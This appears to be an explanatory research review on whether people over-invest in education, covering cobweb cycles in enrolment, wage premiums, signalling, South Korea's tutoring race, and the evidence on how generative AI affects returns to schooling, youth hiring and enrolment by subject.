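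Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the pattern it makes on a supply and demand graph. Peterson cites Freeman (1976) and Ryoo and Rosen (2004) for this approach to enrolment. A student who gave up a course worth 4,000 a year to join the first wave would end up 600 a year worse off. The student would lose by choosing engineering, but that doesn't mean people spend too long in education overall.

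The cycle depends on students assuming that today's pay will last. If they took into account how many others were enrolling, numbers would move much closer to 122 straight away. Some increase in enrolment is the right response to higher pay, so a rush into a subject after its pay rises is not enough to show a cobweb.

### Schools that teach what machines will do

Schools could steer students towards the wrong skills even if they predicted enrolment perfectly. Peterson models a naive planner who uses AI to teach certain skills without foreseeing that AI will also lower the pay for them. Coding could be one of those skills, since AI tutors make it easier to learn and AI assistants can already do much of the routine work. Peterson compares this planner with an informed one, who takes into account AI's effects on both learning and pay.

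Suppose a school divides 100 hours between coding and teamwork. Each skill grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and both are equally valuable, so the best division is 50 hours each. An AI tutor then makes coding lessons 50% more effective. A planner who assumes the value of each skill will stay the same raises coding to about 69 hours. But by the time the students graduate, AI has cut the value of coding skill by 40%, and the best choice would have been about 45 hours. The planner increased coding hours when they should have been reduced, and the students' skills are worth about 3% less than they could have been. The students have not studied too much, since the total is 100 hours in every case.

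In Peterson's model, the gap between the two planners' choices grows as AI becomes more widespread in the workplace. It is larger still if AI tutors also crowd out persistence, which students may develop by struggling with hard problems and which schools rarely measure. Peterson also considers skills for which AI mainly replaces people of middling ability. In coding, for example, a school might take students past the useful basics but stop short of the advanced level at which people still outperform machines.

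All this assumes that AI is best at teaching the skills it will replace. Peterson tested this assumption with a pilot survey in which 20 educators each rated how much AI would improve the teaching of eight skills, covering 90 skills in total. Peterson then used a large language model to rank the skills by how easily AI could replace them at work over the next five to ten years. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.377. Without ties, the two measures would agree about 69% of the time on which of two randomly chosen skills ranks higher. The educators expected AI to be less helpful for teaching skills such as perseverance and ethical reasoning.

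This is weak evidence for the assumption. The educators were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and on average fewer than two of them rated each skill. They gave opinions about teaching, and Peterson did not measure what students learned. The other measure is a language model's forecast and contains no data on pay. Both measures may reflect the same public discussion of AI, in which people often describe coding as something AI can both teach and do. When Peterson extended the analysis to 194 skills, using a language model's judgements to help fill in the missing educator ratings, the correlation fell to 0.295. The survey did not cover whether schools had changed what they teach.

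## Is there evidence that people study more than is worthwhile?

High enrolment doesn't show that people study too much, because they may have good reasons to enrol. A count of graduates in jobs that don't need a degree doesn't show it either, because schooling beyond what a job requires can still pay for itself, as it did for the shop manager in the earlier example.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. To show that education is often a losing investment, researchers must compare what former students earn with what their education cost and what they would have earned without it. To show that too many people enrol for their own good, researchers must estimate the return for students who would not have enrolled if college had been slightly less attractive, because their return can be low even when the average is high. Over-investment is the hardest to establish because it depends on the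 social return as well as the private one.

### What a degree pays

*Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) reports that American workers with a college degree earned about 75% more than those with a high-school diploma in 2023. The gap was 47% in 1961 and grew mostly between 1980 and 2000. Since then it has stayed between about 67% and 80%. Bengali and colleagues attribute the flattening mainly to slower growth in demand for graduates, because technology raised demand for skilled workers more slowly than before and high-school workers became closer substitutes for graduates. A growing supply of graduates, especially women, also contributed.

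More recent figures show the premium falling. An abstract by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), puts it at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. Read on the logarithmic scale that economists normally use, these figures mean a drop from about 87% to about 78%. These levels are not comparable with the 75% above, because the two teams use different parts of the same national survey. The timing of the fall is uncertain, because the series by Bengali and colleagues rose slightly after the pandemic.

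A flat or falling premium counts against the claim that technology is driving an accelerating race for education. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, find that new technologies require skilled workers at first, but fewer as the technologies age. The pace of new technology rose in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. In their model, this raises the college premium by 32% before the rise starts to reverse in the 2010s. Students seem to have noticed, since the share of American high-school graduates who go on to college has slipped slightly over the past decade, according to Advisor Perspectives' *College Graduates Are Down But Not Out in the Job Market* (2026). But the same article mentions research on growing pay inequality among graduates, so a race for the best-paid jobs could continue even though the average graduate's advantage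 has stopped growing.

The premium leaves out what the degree costs. Abel and Deitz (2025), in *Is College Still Worth It?*, estimate that the typical American graduate earns a return of 12.5% a year on the investment. CNBC's *College is worth the money for most graduates, new Fed research finds* reports that a degree cost about $180,000 in total in 2024. Only about $30,000 of that is paid out of pocket over four years, according to CBS News, so pay lost while studying makes up about five sixths of the cost.

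A simplified calculation shows how quickly the return can fall. If study costs 45,000 a year for four years and the graduate then works for 43 years, extra pay of about 27,000 a year gives a return of 12.5%. The table gives the return for different lengths of study and amounts of extra pay, with the same yearly cost and retirement age.

| Case | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Four years of study, full gain in pay | 12.5% |
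| Six years of study, full gain | about 8% |
| Four years of study, half the gain | about 6.5% |
| Six years of study, half the gain | about 3.5% |

The last return is below the 4% interest rate used in earlier examples. Such cases are common. In a companion post, Abel and Deitz find that a degree does not appear to have paid off for at least a quarter of graduates in recent decades, even if they paid the average cost. Some people pay far more because they attend expensive colleges, live on campus or take longer to finish.

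The payoff also depends heavily on the subject. Cooper (2024), in *Does College Pay Off?*, estimates that the median American bachelor's degree is worth about 160,000 dollars over a lifetime after costs, while degrees in engineering, computer science, nursing and economics usually bring 500,000 or more. When certificates, two-year degrees and master's degrees are included, about 31% of students are in programmes that don't pay for themselves.

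These figures are evidence that some people's education turned out not to be worthwhile, though it may still have been a reasonable choice when they made it. It would be more worrying if these people could be identified in advance, because better advice could then keep them out of a bad course. The large differences between subjects suggest that some of them could be.

### Students who only just got in

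Mountjoy (2024), in *Marginal Returns to Public Universities*, comes closer to measuring the return that matters for over-investment. Across all 35 public universities in Texas, the study compares applicants whose test scores were just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, so later differences in pay are probably due to admission. Those who got in were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 5% to 10% more.

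The return was 19% to 23% for the students, who paid little extra because grants covered the additional tuition. It was 10% to 12% when Mountjoy included the cost to the public. If pay reflects output, Texas had admitted too few students. But if some of the extra pay came from beating other applicants to the same jobs, this calculation overstates the gain to society.

The students in Texas also wanted a place at a university, and whether they got one depended on a cutoff. Most of the extra students in areas with robots went to community colleges that were already open to them, and many students at these colleges leave without a qualification. The extra students' returns could be much lower than those of the students in Texas.

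### Graduates in jobs that don't need a degree

In the first quarter of 2026, 41.5% of recent American graduates were in jobs that typically don't require a degree, according to the New York Fed, which classifies jobs using a government database of what each occupation requires. About 5.7% of recent graduates in the labour force were unemployed. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills covers workers of all ages and uses their own reports of what their jobs require. It finds that 23% of workers across the OECD and 37% in England have higher qualifications than their job needs, as reported in The Independent's *England has highest proportion of ‘overqualified’ adults, report finds*. Another method compares workers' schooling with what is usual in their occupation.

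According to Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, the survey asks what qualification someone would usually need to get the job today. Kernohan notes in *The scourge of “overqualification”* that the English result therefore depends on workers' opinions, and that only about 40% of the people sampled responded.

The question can also fail to detect an arms race in education. If so many people have degrees that employers start requiring one for jobs that used to need only a school certificate, graduates in those jobs will truthfully say that a degree is required. The survey will then count them as well matched, so the overeducation rate could fall even as the arms race gets worse.

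The rate also rises and falls with the economy. *Overeducation under different macroeconomic conditions* (Blázquez Cuesta, Pérez Navarro and Sánchez-Mangas, 2024) compares Spaniards who graduated during the Great Recession with those who graduated in the recovery. Graduating in the recession made people more likely to start out overeducated and to stay that way. In the United States, the share of recent graduates who are overeducated for their jobs has risen slightly over the past three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). Another analysis by the institute attributes young graduates' difficulties largely to low hiring across all industries. A weak year for hiring is little evidence of whether a degree will be worth having over 40 years.

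#### Is surplus schooling wasted?

Overeducated workers earn about 15% less on average than people with the same schooling in jobs that use it, according to McGuinness's survey *Overeducation in the Labour Market* (2006). But they usually earn more than people in the same kind of job who have less schooling. In the studies that Leuven and Oosterbeek (2011) review in *Overeducation and Mismatch in the Labor Market*, each year of schooling that a job requires is associated with about 9% higher pay, and each year beyond the requirement with about 4% higher pay.

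On a salary of 40,000, the surplus year brings 1,600 a year, worth about 32,000 over 40 years, well below the 50,000 that a year of study cost in the earlier example. A year that the job requires is worth about 71,000. But students don't know when they enrol which kind of job they will get. If 41.5% of them ended up permanently in jobs that didn't need the year, the year would still be worth about 55,000 on average.

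The estimate that a surplus year adds only 4% to pay is disputed. Graduates who work in non-graduate jobs may be less able than other graduates in ways that surveys don't record, and might have earned less whatever they studied. Bauer (2002) followed the same German workers over time to remove such fixed differences, and most of the apparent effects of overeducation on pay shrank or disappeared. This suggests that part of the pay penalty comes from differences between the workers rather than from wasted schooling.

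McGuinness nevertheless regards overeducation as a potentially serious cost to workers, firms and the economy. Leuven and Oosterbeek are more sceptical, arguing that most of the estimates can't be read as effects of surplus schooling because ability is unmeasured and job requirements are recorded with error. Their objection seems right here. To know whether a graduate working in a shop studied too much, we would need to know what that person would have earned without the degree, and a comparison with graduates in jobs that require a degree doesn't show that.

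### Does the extra pay reflect extra output?

Even if education clearly raises a person's own earnings, the gain could come at other people's expense. One way to test for this is to measure the value of a certificate separately from the value of the learning behind it. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared Americans who barely passed the final exam needed for a diploma with others who barely failed it. The two groups had learned about the same amount, but only one had the diploma. If employers used the diploma as a signal, those who had it should have earned more, but Clark and Martorell found little sign that they did. Employers may learn enough about applicants in other ways, though a university degree could be a stronger signal than a high school diploma.

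Laws that keep pupils in school longer provide a different test. If employers know that the law forced a worker to stay another year, they can't infer anything about the worker's ability from that year, so any extra pay must come from higher productivity. If employers don't know, the extra pay also includes the value of the signal. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, apply this idea to a Norwegian school reform that was more visible to employers in some areas than in others. They estimate that a year of schooling raised pay by 7.9%, with about 70% of the increase coming from productivity and 30% from signalling.

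By that estimate, about 2.4 percentage points of the private gain added nothing to output. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap between private and social returns, but it concerns compulsory schooling several decades ago and depends on what employers knew. It also does not establish over-investment, because education may benefit other workers, and a spillover of about 2.4% per year of schooling would close the gap.

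Estimates of education's spillovers onto other workers' pay range from zero to large. *Estimating the Social Return to Higher Education* (Moretti, 2004) found that when college graduates' share of an American city's workforce rose by 1 percentage point, pay rose by 1.9% for high-school dropouts, 1.6% for high-school graduates and 0.4% for college graduates. The less educated workers' gains don't prove a spillover, because those workers may earn more by becoming scarcer. The college graduates' gain is better evidence, since more competition from other graduates should have lowered their pay. *How Large Are Human-Capital Externalities?* (Acemoglu and Angrist, 2000) used compulsory schooling laws and found spillovers that were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results may differ because those laws mostly affected teenagers, and an extra year of high school may not affect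 other people in the same way as a university degree.

Models of college admission give a different measure of waste. Bodoh-Creed and Hickman's *College Assignment as a Large Contest* (2018) estimates that competition for places costs the equivalent of 91,795 dollars in lifetime earnings, valued in advance, or about half the total cost of a degree. The estimate compares this competition with an all-knowing planner who could assign students to colleges without any contest. No real admissions office could do that, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on what reform could save.

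### Tutoring and status in South Korea

South Korea has some of the best evidence of an educational race because families there pay for so much teaching outside school. About 80% of pupils took some form of private education in 2024, the highest rate on record. Dongwoo Kim (2026) reports in *The Race for Elite Destinations* that children aged 10 to 18 spend about 18 hours a week studying outside school, in addition to more than 25 hours of lessons.

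Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, explain the spending by parents' concern with how their children compare with others. In their model, the satisfaction that parents get from a child's skills is proportional to

ln(h − χ × H)

where h is the child's human capital, H is a benchmark based on other children, and χ is the strength of the comparison. An extra unit of skill adds 1/(h − χH) to this, so it matters more to parents when other children do better. They set χ at 0.078. For a child at the benchmark, the comparison then makes extra skill about 8% more valuable to the parents. For a child with half the benchmark skill, the figure is about 18%. The pressure is therefore strongest on families whose children are behind.

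Kim and colleagues tested whether families influence one another by studying curfews that stopped private academies from teaching after 10 or 11 p.m. The curfews mainly affected richer families, whose children were more likely to attend late classes. When the richest 15% of families in an area spent 10% less on private education, its share of household spending fell by about 0.5 percentage points among families with below-median incomes, from an average of about 6%.

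The estimate is not very secure. It is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationwide changes from year to year. *When one door closes* (Choi and Choi Mendizábal, 2015) also found that the curfews did not significantly reduce total tutoring, partly because high-school students switched to other kinds. Kim and colleagues studied families with middle-school children, so both findings could be correct.

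In their model, Korean women would have 28% more children if parents didn't make these comparisons, because each child would cost less to educate. The best policy for the current generation of parents combines a 22% tax on private education with a child allowance of about 61 dollars a month. It cuts education spending by 39%, but children then grow up with less human capital, and later generations are worse off on average. So parents may be spending more than is best for themselves, but their descendants benefit.

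#### What if tutoring teaches very little?

Dongwoo Kim argues that most spending on private education builds no skill. In a survey of Koreans who were in their last year of high school in 2004, pupils whose families spent twice as much on private education scored about 1.4 percentile points higher in the college entrance exam, before any adjustment. Among pupils at the same school with similar family incomes and teacher ratings, the difference was 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Doubling the spending also made no measurable difference to pay at age 29, and the data rule out an effect of much more than 2% either way.

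Kim's model therefore has two kinds of education. One makes the child more productive, and the other only raises the child's score in a contest for a fixed number of good careers. If every family buys more of the second kind, the same children still get those careers. This can happen even if parents don't care about status. In the calibrated model, the contest uses up 5% of household income.

To estimate the waste, Kim replaces the contest with a lottery for the same number of places. The lottery puts fewer of the most productive people in the preferred careers, so output per unit of labour falls, but only by 0.7%. Couples have 0.24 more children on average. Most households are better off, but the richest fifth lose because they can no longer buy a better chance of a place.

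The near-zero effect of tutoring is the best evidence for this view, but it is also a problem for it. In a race, spending helps the individual family even though it is wasted for society. If twice the tutoring barely raises a child's own score, it isn't clear what the family gets for its money. Kim answers that extra points become very expensive once families already spend a lot, and that parents pay anyway because the prize is so valuable. Parents may instead overestimate what tutoring does, in which case they are making a mistake rather than racing. The survey may also miss some of the benefit. Kim cites other Korean studies that found modest gains in test scores, and one in which tutoring helped children of less educated parents get into college.

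Taehoon Kim, an economist at Kyung Hee University, found that a 1% rise in tutoring costs per pupil was associated with a fertility rate about 0.19% to 0.26% lower the next year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Taehoon Studies Private Education Spending and Fertility Rates*. The association was much stronger for second and third children. Kuhle cites this research as evidence of an educational arms race, but it doesn't settle whether people study more than is worthwhile, because expensive education can lead parents to have fewer children even if every lesson is useful.

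#### Is technology behind the Korean race?

The details don't support a connection between private education in South Korea and industrial robots, though the country has more robots per worker than any other. Participation in private education fell from 77% in 2007 to about 68% in 2016, while Korean factories kept adding robots. Dongwoo Kim also compared women born in 1970–75 with those born in 1976–81, who had fewer children, and found that a change in how many children people wanted explained most of the decline. When only the contest and the returns to education changed in the model, it fitted the data far worse and implied that the contest had become weaker.

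Korean families compete for careers in licensed professions, teaching, government, public bodies and large firms, which together employ about 18% of adults aged 30 to 45. Regular government jobs pay only about 4% more than other jobs held by similar people, so much of their appeal must come from something other than pay. Kim points to security, pensions and social standing. Automation could intensify this competition by making other jobs less secure, even if it doesn't raise the pay for skill, but nobody has tested this.

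Adding places might not end such a race. In 2024 the government announced 2,000 medical-school places a year on top of the existing 3,058. The number of high-school graduates who registered for the entrance exam, many of them to retake it, rose to 161,784, the highest in about twenty years.

### The study that is missing

No study appears to have measured whether automation causes over-investment in education. The research on robots and enrolment shows that more people study, and in some cases more graduate, but it doesn't track their later pay closely enough to show whether the extra study was worthwhile. The models of educational races don't include robots, and the studies of signalling and spillovers concern schooling in general.

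One way to test this would be to combine data on robot exposure with college admission cutoffs like those in Texas. Within each area, a study could compare the later earnings of applicants who just got in with those of applicants who just missed out, then test whether the return to college was lower where more robots had arrived. Comparing the earnings of people who grew up in areas with many robots and areas with few would not be enough. Robots lower local pay directly, so people from exposed areas might earn less even if studying had been an excellent decision. Many of the Americans who enrolled in response to robots between 1993 and 2007 are now in their thirties and forties, so tax records should already cover a large part of their careers.

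That would give the private return. To find the social return, researchers would also have to measure how much of the new graduates' extra pay came at the expense of people who compete with them for jobs. They could do this by comparing job markets that started with similar numbers of robots but where colleges expanded by different amounts. They would also need to lower the estimated cost of study where robots have already taken school leavers' jobs, because the economy gives up less output when people there study.

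## What happens to the value of schooling when machines can do graduates' work?

Industrial robots mostly took over manual work, so a degree gave some protection against them. Generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images on request, can do many of the tasks that students learn at college. In the earlier example, a fall in graduates' pay from 43,000 to 42,000 was enough to make a year of study a bad investment. AI could therefore have the opposite effect to robots and give people a reason to study less.

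### How far AI overlaps with what colleges teach

Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, measured how much the content of courses at 1,019 American colleges overlaps with what machines can do. Light extracted verb-object pairs, such as "analyze data" and "write essays", from course descriptions and compared them with the tasks in robot patents and with ratings of the abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

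The typical subject overlaps much less with robots than the average occupation does, but about half a standard deviation more with language models. Statistics, data science and computer science overlap most with language models, followed by English and the social sciences.

This overlap, called AI exposure, does not show whether AI replaces people or helps them. Schools still teach arithmetic, although machines do it better, because later learning depends on it. People may also need a skill to check a machine's work. Researchers have to look at pay to find out whether schooling has lost value.

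### Codified and practice-based knowledge

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, predict that AI lowers the return to schooling but raises the return to early work experience. They divide a worker's knowledge into two kinds. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach. Practice-based knowledge comes from doing the work, as when a surgeon can feel that the tension in a tissue is wrong. Schooling mainly provides the first kind and experience the second. In their model, a worker's output is

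output = Q × F(E + M, T)

where E is the worker's own codified knowledge, M is the codified knowledge that AI supplies, T is practice-based knowledge and Q covers everything else that affects productivity. The function F combines the two kinds of knowledge, and pay is proportional to output. The model adds E and M together because it treats them as perfect substitutes.

Suppose one worker has 100 units of codified knowledge and another, with an extra year of schooling, has 116. If AI gives each of them 25 more units, they have 125 and 141. Both produce more than before, but the second worker's lead in knowledge shrinks from 16% to about 13%. If pay is proportional to the square root of codified knowledge, the extra year raises pay by 7.7% without AI and by 6.2% with it.

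The general formula is

return to a year of schooling = λ × θ × h

where λ is the rate at which a year of schooling adds to E, θ is the weight of codified knowledge in output, and h is E ÷ (E + M), the worker's own share of the codified knowledge. More AI always lowers h. It can raise or lower θ, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues show that θ never rises enough to prevent the return from falling.

The prediction about experience also assumes that the two kinds of knowledge are complements, so that judgement becomes more valuable when facts and standard methods are easy to obtain. People learn fastest in their first years at work, so those years should gain the most value. But some of what older workers know applies only to older methods, and AI may make it obsolete. An extra year of experience could therefore become worth more early in a career and less later.

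### What happened to pay after ChatGPT

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested these predictions using American survey data on hourly pay from 2018 to June 2026. They compared occupations in the top quarter for AI exposure, such as software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with occupations in the bottom quarter, such as truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters. Their exposure index dates from before ChatGPT, so later changes in pay could not influence it.

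Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in the exposed occupations (a log point is about 1%). Afterwards, the figure was 6.9. In the unexposed occupations, it was 1.7 in both periods. The return to schooling in exposed occupations therefore fell by about 0.55 log points relative to the others (standard error 0.19), or about 7% of its earlier value.

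The student in the earlier example gained 3,000 on a salary of 40,000, which is also 7.5%. With a return 0.55 points lower, the gain would be about 2,780 a year, worth 55,000 over 40 years instead of 59,000. The year of study cost 50,000, so it would still pay. The student would lose money only if the return fell by more than twice that much.

The return to experience in exposed occupations changed as predicted. For someone with three years of experience, another year now adds 0.26 log points more than before. At fifteen years there is no clear change, and at twenty-five years another year adds 0.12 log points less. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe this as a shift in favour of less experienced workers, but it raises the value of their next year of experience, not their current pay. Added together, the yearly changes widened the pay gap between a beginner and someone with fifteen years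 of experience by about 2.7%.

#### How secure is the result?

The fall in the return to schooling is similar in most of the checks, but not in all of them.

| Version of the analysis | Change in the return to a year of schooling, log points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 |
| Same limit on recorded earnings in every year | −0.53 |
| Each occupation has its own earlier returns to schooling and experience | −0.58 |
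| Computer and mathematical occupations left out | −0.49 |
| A different measure of AI exposure | −0.42 |
| Recorded earnings of top earners taken at face value after the 2023 rule change | −0.09 |
| Pretend date of January 2020, using data to 2021 | −0.02 |

The −0.09 comes from how the survey protects top earners' privacy. Until March 2023, it recorded a fixed cap of about 2,885 dollars a week for anyone who earned more. Since then it has phased in a monthly average for the highest earners. The rule affects 11.5% of observations in exposed occupations and 0.7% in the others. In the main estimate, Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume only that these people earned more than a known minimum, and infer the rest from a bell curve. Treating the averages as actual pay gives all top earners in a month the same pay, however long they studied, which hides part of the return to schooling. The main estimate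 therefore seems more reliable, but it depends on the bell curve describing high pay well.

A comparison between two groups of low-exposure occupations is more troubling because it shows a similar-sized fall in the return to schooling, although AI should have had little effect on either group. Something other than AI can evidently produce a fall this large. However, the gap between those groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, whereas the main comparison shows no earlier trend.

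The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in the return to schooling to AI. The return fell by 0.91 points in the first year after ChatGPT's release, but the later effects were smaller on average, even though AI became much more capable and more widely used. The results for experience depend less on how top earners are treated, but the early-career gain is much weaker with the alternative measure of exposure.

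Even if AI caused the fall, schooling may still be as productive as before. Employers may rely less on education as a signal of ability, for example because they have found other ways to judge applicants. The private return would then fall while the social return stayed the same, and any over-investment due to signalling would shrink.

#### Why this is not the whole college premium

These estimates compare people in the same occupation, so the estimated fall of 0.55 points leaves out the benefit of entering a better-paid one. Much of the value of a degree comes from that benefit. Before ChatGPT, pay in the exposed group was about 90% higher than in the unexposed group. A student who becomes a financial manager instead of a waiter gets most of the benefit of a degree from the change of occupation.

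The total premium could therefore rise while the return within occupations falls. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a working paper by Absawy that uses the same survey and reports a rising education premium, although they suspect how top earners are treated affects the comparison. The total premium could also fall by more than their estimate if AI makes it harder for graduates to enter the well-paid occupations.

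### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employers have been hiring fewer young people in those occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month using records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it grown as it did in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

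The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others, and basic pay changed little. The decline in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work did not show the same decline.

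Three findings make it uncertain how much of this AI caused. First, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. All graduate jobs may have been doing badly for some other reason. Or AI may harm graduate jobs in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure.

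Second, the gap over 2022–2024 was only 2 percentage points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

Third, employment in the exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had been falling back since 2020. Those gains had disappeared by late 2022, but employment then fell another 17 points.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to the age of 30. Exposed jobs in this group include bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks. AI can therefore lower the pay that students give up while studying, which encourages them to study, as well as the pay they hope to earn afterwards, which discourages them.

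#### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that researchers may be blaming AI for unemployment that has another cause. Using unemployment benefit claims, they find that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The rise closely followed interest rates. Once they allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, they find no further effect in the period after ChatGPT's release.

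Benefit claims miss many new graduates, who often have no previous job to base a claim on, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT appeared, the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates. They were also less likely to enter well-paid jobs of any kind, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general, not only for those whose work AI can do.

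This is good evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about what happened later, because the LinkedIn data on new jobs stop in December 2024. In the payroll data, the shortfall among young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The payroll estimate also barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. AI seems likely to have contributed to the more recent losses, but nobody has shown how much.

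If high interest rates caused the decline in hiring, it may recover before a student who enrols today graduates, but it may not if AI was the cause.

Frank and colleagues also used three million course syllabuses to compare what graduates had studied. After ChatGPT's release, among graduates in highly exposed occupations, those whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks found jobs sooner and earned somewhat more. This is compatible with the lower return to a year of schooling, because it compares the content of courses, not their length. But the salaries are estimated from details such as job title and employer, the effects are small, and more able students may have chosen the exposed courses.

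#### Will employers still train people?

Employers may also cut formal training. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) showed recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms descriptions of how AI might automate an occupation. The recruiters planned fewer training places, especially when AI would take over more of the work or do so sooner.

A firm might cut training because it expects to need fewer trained specialists, or even though it will still need them. The second case, which is closer to the loss of junior tasks described earlier, accounts for less than a third of the average cut, but a larger share in routine and AI-exposed occupations. Firms gave these plans in response to hypothetical cases, so actual cuts could be smaller or larger. If firms do cut training, some school leavers who wanted an apprenticeship may end up in full-time education because no employer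 would train them.

### Are students avoiding exposed subjects?

Students have begun to move away from some subjects exposed to AI, mainly computing. Light compared enrolment in different subjects within the same colleges. Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, a subject one standard deviation more exposed to AI lost about 1.5% of its enrolment relative to other subjects. The effect has grown each year, and there was no such trend before ChatGPT.

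*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found students were leaving the subjects most at risk from AI. A study by EIG, an American research group, seems to contradict this. It found that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher than in 2017. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study classifies subjects, especially engineering, and which years it compares.

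| Study | Basis for ranking subjects | Engineering | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Tasks in course descriptions | Less exposed | 2022–23 to 2025–26 | Enrolment 1.5% lower per standard deviation of exposure |
| EIG | AI exposure of the jobs graduates take | Highly exposed | Compared with 2017 | Most exposed degrees up 8% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Lichtenberg | Risk that AI automates those jobs | Safer | 2025–26 | Two computing majors down over 10%, health and engineering up about 3% on average |

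Engineering is growing, so it raises the total for exposed subjects in EIG's figures and for safer subjects in the other two. The starting year matters because computing boomed until the early 2020s. Suppose exposed degrees had 100 students in 2017, 107 in 2022 and 108 in 2025, while other degrees grew by 4% after 2022. Exposed degrees would have grown by 8% since 2017, but more slowly than other degrees since ChatGPT's release in 2022. In EIG's figures for 2024 to 2025, degrees with greater exposure tended to grow more slowly, although the relationship falls just short of statistical significance.

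All three studies show a decline in computing, which has since become steeper. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), based on colleges' own records, gives the following changes between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026.

| Level of study | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
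| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Undergraduate computing enrollment at four-year colleges had already fallen 3.6% the year before, according to *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together the two falls come to about 16%.

The fall in computing enrolment may have causes other than AI. Students who joined the computing boom have been graduating into a weak market for technology jobs, so the fall may be part of a cobweb cycle like the one described earlier. Some students may also have switched to closely related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse reports rapid growth in data science and data analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. Light ranks data science among the subjects most exposed to AI, so these students are not avoiding AI. Others learn about AI without majoring in computing. At the University of Florida, 71% of students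 who graduated in spring 2026 had taken at least one AI course.

In the Lumina Foundation and Gallup poll mentioned earlier, 16% of bachelor's students said they had already changed subject because of AI. Such a large share could still fit Light's small effect if most of the moves cancelled out. For example, if 9 in every 100 students left exposed subjects and 7 moved into them, 16% would have changed subject, but exposed subjects would have lost a net 2 students. Some students may also have named AI as the reason for a change they would have made anyway.

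### More study, less study or different study?

In the United States, students so far seem mainly to be changing what they study rather than turning away from college. Total enrolment in autumn 2026 was 0.2% higher than a year earlier, and undergraduate enrolment was 0.6% higher, though the growth of the previous few years has almost stopped. Barshay (2026) points out in *Americans may have soured on college* that people's opinion of college has changed much more than their behaviour. The autumn figures are preliminary and come from about 46% of institutions, according to Palmer and Knott (2026) in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*.

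Fewer people are pursuing graduate study. Master's enrolment fell by 3.7% in autumn 2026. Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health had already fallen by about 10% between 2024 and 2025.

The opposite happened with robots, when school leavers who could not find work went to community college. A new graduate who can't find a job because of AI gives up little pay by taking a master's degree, so enrolment should have risen if nothing else had changed. Students may have concluded that another degree would not help. But new limits on federal loans for graduate students took effect in 2026, and the number of international graduate students fell by 5.9% in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Either could explain much of the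 decline, and we cannot separate their effects from those of AI using the enrolment data.

Shorter courses are growing fastest. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in undergraduate certificate programmes rose by 10.2% in spring 2026. There is less evidence of a rush into manual trades. Enrolment rose by 2.8% at public two-year colleges that focus on vocational courses, but by 5.5% at those that mainly prepare students to transfer to a four-year college. Students who feared that AI would make degrees worthless would be unlikely to choose a college that prepares them for one.

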